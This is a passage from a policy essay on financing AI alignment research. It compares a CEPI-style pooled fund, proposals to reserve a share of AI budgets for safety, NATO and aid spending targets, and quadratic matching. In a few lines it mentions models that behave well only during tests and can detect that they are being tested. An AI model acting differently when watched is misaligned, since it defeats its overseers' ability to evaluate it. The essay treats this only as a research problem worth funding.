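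The strongest case for pooling is that it makes small contributions useful. Norway's pledge comes to about $21 million a year, which by Gouglas's estimate would not take one vaccine through early trials. Combined with other countries' money, it helps pay for a portfolio of vaccines, and the donors avoid developing the same vaccine twice. Countries willing to contribute therefore get a better return, but pooling does little to make others pay.

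Pooled funding through CEPI also did not make countries share the finished vaccines. By 2021, rich countries had signed contracts for most of the early Covid-19 doses, and Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX, a programme that CEPI ran with WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half that number. India, one of CEPI's founders, halted most exports from the world's largest vaccine maker when cases surged at home. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

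An alignment fund would largely avoid the problem of hoarding, because published methods, unlike vaccine doses, don't run out when countries use them. A government could hoard a method only by keeping it secret, and the terms of a grant can forbid that.

### What an alignment fund would need

CEPI has received roughly $3.6 billion in less than ten years, or about $375 million a year. An alignment fund of that size would far exceed the British, American, Canadian and Indian safety research budgets combined. It would still be about a tenth of the lower estimate of optimal spending for the United States alone.

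The existing pooled funds for AI safety are much smaller. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has just over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. Its listed backers include no government. Ho and colleagues modelled joint safety research on CERN. They used Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, as one model for a partnership to spread access to advanced AI. A fund like CEPI would combine parts of both models, with public and private donors paying for research in many existing laboratories.

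The fund would need a list of research problems, such as how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. The Singapore agenda and the expert survey described earlier would be reasonable starting points. WHO draws up the list of diseases, so CEPI's donors don't fully control the priorities. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 recommended a body that would bring together national AI safety authorities, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. That body might draw up the list for AI.

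Keeping the list separate from the donors would protect the fund's independence. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that donors strongly influence an international organisation's mission. More than 75% of WHO's budget comes from voluntary contributions that donors can withdraw at any time. The neglect of Bundibugyo is a reason to reserve some money for problems that aren't on the list, and to pay for testing tools and computing that researchers could quickly apply to a new problem.

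The invented figures below illustrate how staged grants could let a fund try many ideas without paying to complete all of them.

| Stage | Teams | Grant per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the idea on small models | 20 | $1m | $20m |
| Have another team repeat it on larger models | 5 | $6m | $30m |
| Try it on a leading company's model | 2 | $25m | $50m |

The programme costs $100 million, whereas taking all 20 ideas through every stage would cost $640 million. The saving depends on reviewers choosing well. If they wrongly reject good ideas 30% of the time at each of the two decisions, a good idea has only a 49% chance of reaching the final stage.

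The fund could choose between teams working on detection by planting hidden flaws in models and counting how many each team finds. Theoretical work has no such test, and a mathematician may have nothing to show after a year. The fund would do better to support her for five or ten years and rely on other mathematicians to judge her work. Longer support would also fill a gap left by the Alignment Project, whose grants last two years at most.

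The last stage requires a company to provide access to its models. As with a joint laboratory, some governments could contribute access instead of cash. Companies might agree because they would get a tested method without paying for the failed ones. If they refused, the fund could test methods only on openly available models, and a method that worked on those might fail on more advanced ones.

The fund could require researchers to publish within, say, six months and let any developer use the method for free. If a recipient stopped work, the fund would have the right to give the method and data to another team, as in CEPI's contracts. These terms would need an exception for findings that could help someone cause harm. Lucera discusses a similar problem with AI tools for designing vaccines, which could also have dangerous uses.

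Universities would accept these terms more readily than AI companies would. A company with billions of dollars in revenue wouldn't give up a valuable trade secret for a $6 million grant. The fund should therefore leave commercially useful work to companies.

Governments would have a reason to join if members received the results during those six months, before publication. Everyone else would have to wait, and even six months could be too long for a method that prevents accidents.

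CEPI started with funding from three governments and two foundations, Gates and Wellcome, so an alignment fund could start without the United States or China. Britain and Canada already fund alignment research together, and private donors have far more money for AI safety than the two foundations pledged to CEPI at its launch.

Donors could offer to match governments' contributions. A country that gets 4% of the world's benefit from alignment research gains from paying alone only if each dollar of research brings the world more than $25. If a foundation matches each dollar the country pays, the threshold falls to $12.50. But this works only if the foundation wouldn't have spent the matching money on the research anyway. Coefficient Giving would probably spend much of its money on AI safety whatever governments did, and if it used that money as the match, the country's dollar would add only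 one dollar of research.

Binding pledges, perhaps with bonds, would help with the problem CEPI has had in Washington. A parliament could commit ten years of payments while it was worried about AI, and a later government would find them hard to withhold. Borrowing against those payments makes sense only if the fund can find enough good researchers to support now.

### Where vaccines are easier

Researchers can measure how well a vaccine works. An Ebola vaccine trial, for example, can enrol contacts of confirmed patients. If 40 of 1,000 unvaccinated contacts fall ill, against 8 of 1,000 vaccinated ones, the vaccine has prevented 80% of cases (1 − 8/40), and a regulator can decide whether that is good enough. Alignment researchers can test their methods on flaws they plant in a model, but this is a poorer test, because natural flaws may be harder to find and the model may detect that it is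 being tested. They also cannot run a trial on the catastrophe they most want to prevent.

A successful vaccine also has a clear route to the people who need it. The Serum Institute of India has made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine while trials continue. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes a "push-pull" strategy for Bundibugyo, in which CEPI pays for development and Gavi creates demand for the vaccine. No organisation buys alignment methods on the public's behalf, so a fund would still depend on developers choosing to adopt them.

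CEPI can consider a disease largely solved once a good vaccine is on the market, at least until the virus changes. An alignment method may stop working when companies build models in a new way, so an alignment fund would have to retest old methods while developing new ones. Its donors would see fewer finished products for their money, and CEPI has struggled to meet its fundraising targets even with licensed vaccines to show donors.

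Late funding is also more useful against an epidemic than it would be against an AI disaster. The $50 million that the United States promised four weeks into the Ebola outbreak could still help, because the outbreak went on for months and most of its victims hadn't yet caught the virus. A serious loss of control over an AI system might leave no time to start a research programme. An alignment fund would therefore need to raise most of its money before such an event, when raising it would be harder.

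## Proposals to reserve a share of AI budgets for safety

Some AI researchers have proposed that companies and governments always spend a fixed share of their AI budgets on safety. The best-known figure is one third. This rule would be simpler than CEPI's arrangement, in which donors decide every five years how much to give.

### The proposals

The one-third figure comes from two texts published within days of each other in October 2023. One is a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023). They called on leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They didn't say which budget the governments'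 share would come from, but they probably meant each government's own spending on AI R&D.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on both major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this as comparable to spending on capability, although capability could still receive up to twice as much. Much of the money would not go to alignment research, because it would also pay for defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Bengio also signed the Ditchley statement, so the two texts do not support the figure independently, and neither gives a calculation for it. The later statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), did not repeat the figure.

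OpenAI made its own pledge in July 2023, promising 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Because the amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall to 2.5% after three years. OpenAI dissolved the research team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

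The most detailed recent proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under it, the US government would require leading AI companies to use a minimum share of all their computing power for safety research and publish the results. The share would start at about 5% and might rise to 25%. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. The group wrote the proposal in about a week and calls its ideas tentative.

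| Who would pay | Amount | Taken from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | At least one third | Their AI R&D spending | Call, 2023 |
| Government agencies | "At least the same proportion" | Not stated | Call, 2023 |
| Major tech companies and public funders | At least one third | Their AI R&D budgets | Call, 2023 |
| OpenAI | 20% over four years | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Pledge, 2023 |
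| Leading American AI companies | 5%, perhaps rising to 25% | All their computing power | Proposed regulation, 2026 |
| US government | $20m a year | No share specified | Bill, 2026 |

The last row is the House committee's bill for CAISI, the American testing centre. It is the only draft law in the table, and it specifies a sum instead of a share. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't set aside any computing power for safety research.

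### One third of what?

In Britain, the amount that a fixed share would reserve for safety depends heavily on which budget it is taken from. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, plans to spend £400 million a year directly on AI. The whole British AI programme, including computing infrastructure, support for companies and the AI Security Institute, costs as much as £1.25 billion a year.

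| Share for safety | Of the research funder's AI spending | Of the whole AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4m a year | £12.5m a year |
| 10% | £40m a year | £125m a year |
| One third | £133m a year | £417m a year |

The largest figure is about 100 times the smallest. The AI Security Institute will have about £90 million a year if it spends its October 2026 money by March 2030. Britain therefore already exceeds 1% of both the research budget and the whole programme, and 10% of the research budget, but not 10% of the whole programme. To reach one third, the institute would need about one and a half times as much money if the share were based on the research budget, and more than four times as much if it were based on the whole programme.

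Because the British programmes overlap, the second base may be as low as £570 million a year, and a third of that would be about £190 million.

Based on the ratios calculated earlier, Britain's institute gets between 7% and 17% of combined capability and safety spending, Canada's about 2% and the American centre about 0.5%, all well below a third.

### Reasons to use a share

A fixed share gives governments a common standard. If France or Canada spends 10% of its AI budget on alignment and another country spends 2%, a minister there who wants more alignment funding can point to the difference, and journalists can report it without having to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

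A share rule could also help with domestic politics. Legislators like to fund supercomputers because voters can see them. Each new supercomputer would bring some money for safety, so alignment researchers would not need to win a separate argument for funding every year.

A share also has the advantage of growing with the industry. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Gan. A safety budget set at 6% of the first figure and then left unchanged would be only 1.5% of the second. Congress's $10 million for CAISI is also a fixed sum, so it would shrink relative to the industry's spending as that spending grows.

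Gan also offers some support for committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. His model of an AI company considers 13 possibilities for how safety research might work. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the best fixed shares chosen in advance keep the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a regulator could achieve by choosing a fixed share after learning which possibility is true. The comparison covers only fixed shares, and Gan assumes the level of underlying danger. When safety work also advances capability, choosing in advance can raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 points, even in a case where customers can use all the computing power that research later frees.

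### Why the right amount may differ

The best level of safety spending depends on how much risk research can remove, which may not rise in proportion to capability spending. If doubling capability spending also doubled the removable risk, the global optimum in the earlier worked example would rise by about half, from 20.6% to 30.6% of world income, whereas a fixed share would double the safety budget.

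A government's AI budget is also a poor guide to the danger from AI. If Britain cancelled a computing centre, a share rule would cut its alignment budget, even though American and Chinese companies' models would be just as risky as before. In the United States, a third of the roughly $2.9 billion a year in federal AI contracts would be about $970 million, which would be a huge increase but still less than a third of the lower estimate of the total spending that would be best for Americans.

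The best share may also change over time. In Gan's model, a company that gives safety research a constant 14.8% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving about 26% early on and 5% later lowers it to 52% at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early makes everything that follows safer. When computing power is growing quickly, a constant share means that most of the safety computing happens late.

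A government could address some of these problems by setting a minimum sum as well as a share, and reviewing both every few years. The minimum would protect safety research when capability budgets fall, though the rule would be less simple.

### Relabelling and measurement

Reserving a share of AI budgets for safety gives governments an incentive to label other spending "safety". Britain's October 2026 package would have met a one-third requirement immediately, because HM Treasury labelled two-thirds of it "AI Security", though perhaps only 5% will go to alignment research.

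Companies could do the same with research that makes their products more powerful. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell the two kinds apart, because companies know more about the work and most research is a mixture of both. It proposes requiring companies to publish the research. A company that did capability research under this rule would pay for all the computing and then share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work. The rule would also turn private alignment research into a global public good.

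However, if companies had to publish all their code, they might keep their best models out of the experiments to protect trade secrets, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built. It would also start with a share low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability.

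Even genuine safety research may speed up AI development. In its forecasts, the group assumes that 70% of computing power goes to outside customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to capability research. It also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to capability research would, which brings the effective capability share to 10%.

The share is also hard to measure, even for a company that wants to be open about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how AI companies divide their computing power, and includes Anthropic's own figures. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relied on approximate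 labels and that the company plans its computing as a single pool. If half of that pool went to research, as Gan assumes in his model, safety work used about 3% of the total. A legal minimum of 25% of all computing would be about eight times as high.

Computing power is also only one measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A mathematician working on a proof may use almost none, so a rule based on computing power could push companies towards large experiments and away from theory. A rule based on spending would count the mathematician's salary, but it would give companies more room to decide which salaries to classify as safety spending.

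### Could the field use the money?

A third of AI R&D spending would be far more than AI safety research has ever received. If half of Anthropic's $5.56 billion in quarterly computing costs were for research, a third of that research spending would alone be about $3.7 billion a year, twice what all the private donors described earlier expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of researchers with the right skills among the main obstacles to progress. Giving each of the 105 areas in their survey $10 million over two years would cost $525 million a year, roughly a third of the budget for Britain's whole AI programme. Some of those areas overlap, and experts rated many unpromising.

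This isn't a hard limit. O'Brien and colleagues also identify eight areas that experts rated as important but too difficult for a $10 million programme, including understanding how models reason and controlling access to them. They think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting many years. Computing can also use a lot of money, especially if AI systems do more of the research. But a government that adopted a one-third rule immediately would probably waste much of the first year's budget. It could instead raise the share gradually and spend the early money on training researchers.

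### What happened to earlier targets

Governments have previously set targets for spending a fixed share of national income on defence and foreign aid. In 2014, NATO members that spent less than 2% of national income on defence agreed to aim for that level within a decade. In 2025, the alliance set a target of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure. For foreign aid, the UN General Assembly asked rich countries in 1970 to give 0.7% of national income by the middle of the decade.

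| Target | Countries meeting it |
|---|---|
| NATO, 2% on defence | 3 in 2014; 7 in 2022; all 31 with armed forces in 2025 (estimate) |
| NATO, 3.5% on core defence by 2035 | 3 in 2025 (estimate) |
| UN, 0.7% on aid | 4 in 2024 |

For eight years, NATO's 2% target did little to change the number of members meeting it. Most reached 2% only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, under heavy American pressure. The count understates earlier progress, since European members and Canada had already raised their combined defense spending from about 1.4% of income to about 1.7% by 2021. But Russia had also seized Crimea in 2014, so the target may not have caused that increase either.

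No comparable emergency has pushed governments to raise aid, and its benefits go mostly to foreigners. Rich donor countries gave an average of 0.33% of national income in 2024, about the same as when the UN adopted the target. Alignment research is more like defence, because it also protects the citizens who pay for it. NATO's experience suggests that a target can help governments coordinate once they are frightened, but that they may ignore it until then.

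Putting a spending share into law doesn't guarantee it. Britain's foreign aid reached 0.7% of national income in 2013, and Parliament made that target a legal duty in 2015, but the law only required ministers to explain any shortfall to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% from 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% to help pay for more defence spending.

Aid also provides evidence of relabelling. International rules let donors count some of the cost of hosting refugees at home as aid, and in 2022 these costs took up about 29% of the British aid budget. The government was treating its 0.5% target as a ceiling, so much of that money came out of projects abroad, though the Treasury provided some extra. Governments have also been tempted to relabel spending to fit NATO's looser 1.5% category. Italian ministers suggested that a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count towards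 it.

A minimum spending target can become a maximum, as Denmark's foreign aid budget shows. Denmark gave 0.85% of its national income in 2015, and a new government then cut the budget to around 0.7%, the UN target. The target may have prevented a deeper cut, but it also made a cut to that level easier to defend. A country that adopted a 10% share for AI safety might similarly settle at 10%, even if the best amount were much higher.

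A lesser-known NATO guideline is closer to the AI proposals because it sets aside a share of a budget. Members are meant to spend at least 20% of their defence money on major equipment and the research behind it, though equipment is easier to count than alignment research. Seven members met the guideline in 2014, and nearly all did by 2024. Meeting it was probably easier than reaching 2% because a country could do so without increasing its total budget, and rising budgets left room for new equipment.

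A one-third rule would also allow free riding, because a country with no AI programme would owe nothing even if alignment research protected its citizens as much as anyone else's. Under a target based on national income, like those for aid and defence, every country would owe something.

### Matching contributions

Matching rules let each contributor choose how much to give, but each dollar given funds more research. With a one-for-one match, a project receives $2 million when a company gives $1 million.

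*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a more elaborate form of matching funds called quadratic financing. Developers of the largest models would have to join a government insurance scheme and pay a fee each time they trained one, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Developers would then give money to the safety projects they thought most likely to lower their future fees, and the government would use the collected fees to add to those gifts.

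Under the formula, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019, a project that receives contributions c₁, c₂ and so on gets a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The government pays the difference between F and the contributions themselves, so a project with many supporters receives a much larger match than one with a single rich backer:

| Contributions | Project receives | Government pays |
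|---|---|---|
| One company gives $4m | $4m | 0 |
| Two companies give $2m each | $8m | $4m |
| Four companies give $1m each | $16m | $12m |

If each of four companies gains 40 cents from an extra dollar of research, the group gains $1.60, so the research is worth funding, but no company will pay for it alone.

| Rule | Research bought by one more dollar | Value to the company that gives it |
|---|---|---|
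| No match | $1 | $0.40 |
| One-for-one match | $2 | $0.80 |
| Quadratic match, four equal contributors | $4 | $1.60 |

Only the quadratic match makes it worth giving another dollar. More generally, a contributor's last dollar adds (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars of research. The contributor stops when that amount, multiplied by its own marginal benefit MBᵢ, equals 1, which means

MBᵢ = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)

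This adds up to 1 across all contributors, which is Samuelson's condition for the best level of spending. The one-for-one match meets that condition only when there are two equal contributors.

The result includes only the benefits to contributors. Trout relies on the insurance fees to make developers care about harm to everyone else, so if the fees are too low, developers will contribute too little. Developers would also decide which projects received public money, and they might neglect ideas that didn't suit their existing products.

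The formula is easy to abuse. A company that secretly split a $4 million gift among four partners would turn it into $16 million. Trout acknowledges this and says the scheme would need defences against collusion and fraud, and more real-world testing.

Governments could use the same formula for an international fund, but the problem could be worse. If 100 governments each gave $10,000, their $1 million would attract a match of $99 million. A rich country could pay small ones to take part. There is also no world government to fund the match. A philanthropist could fund it, but might have given much of the money to safety research anyway.

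Countries could instead match one another by agreeing to spend the same share of their income. In the earlier example with ten equal countries, each gets 42 cents of benefit from the first dollar it spends alone. If all ten commit to the same share, each country's dollar comes with nine others, and it gets $4.16 of benefit. But once the others had committed, a country that left would lose at most 42 cents of benefit for every dollar it saved. The agreement would therefore need to penalize countries that missed the target, which neither NATO nor the UN does.
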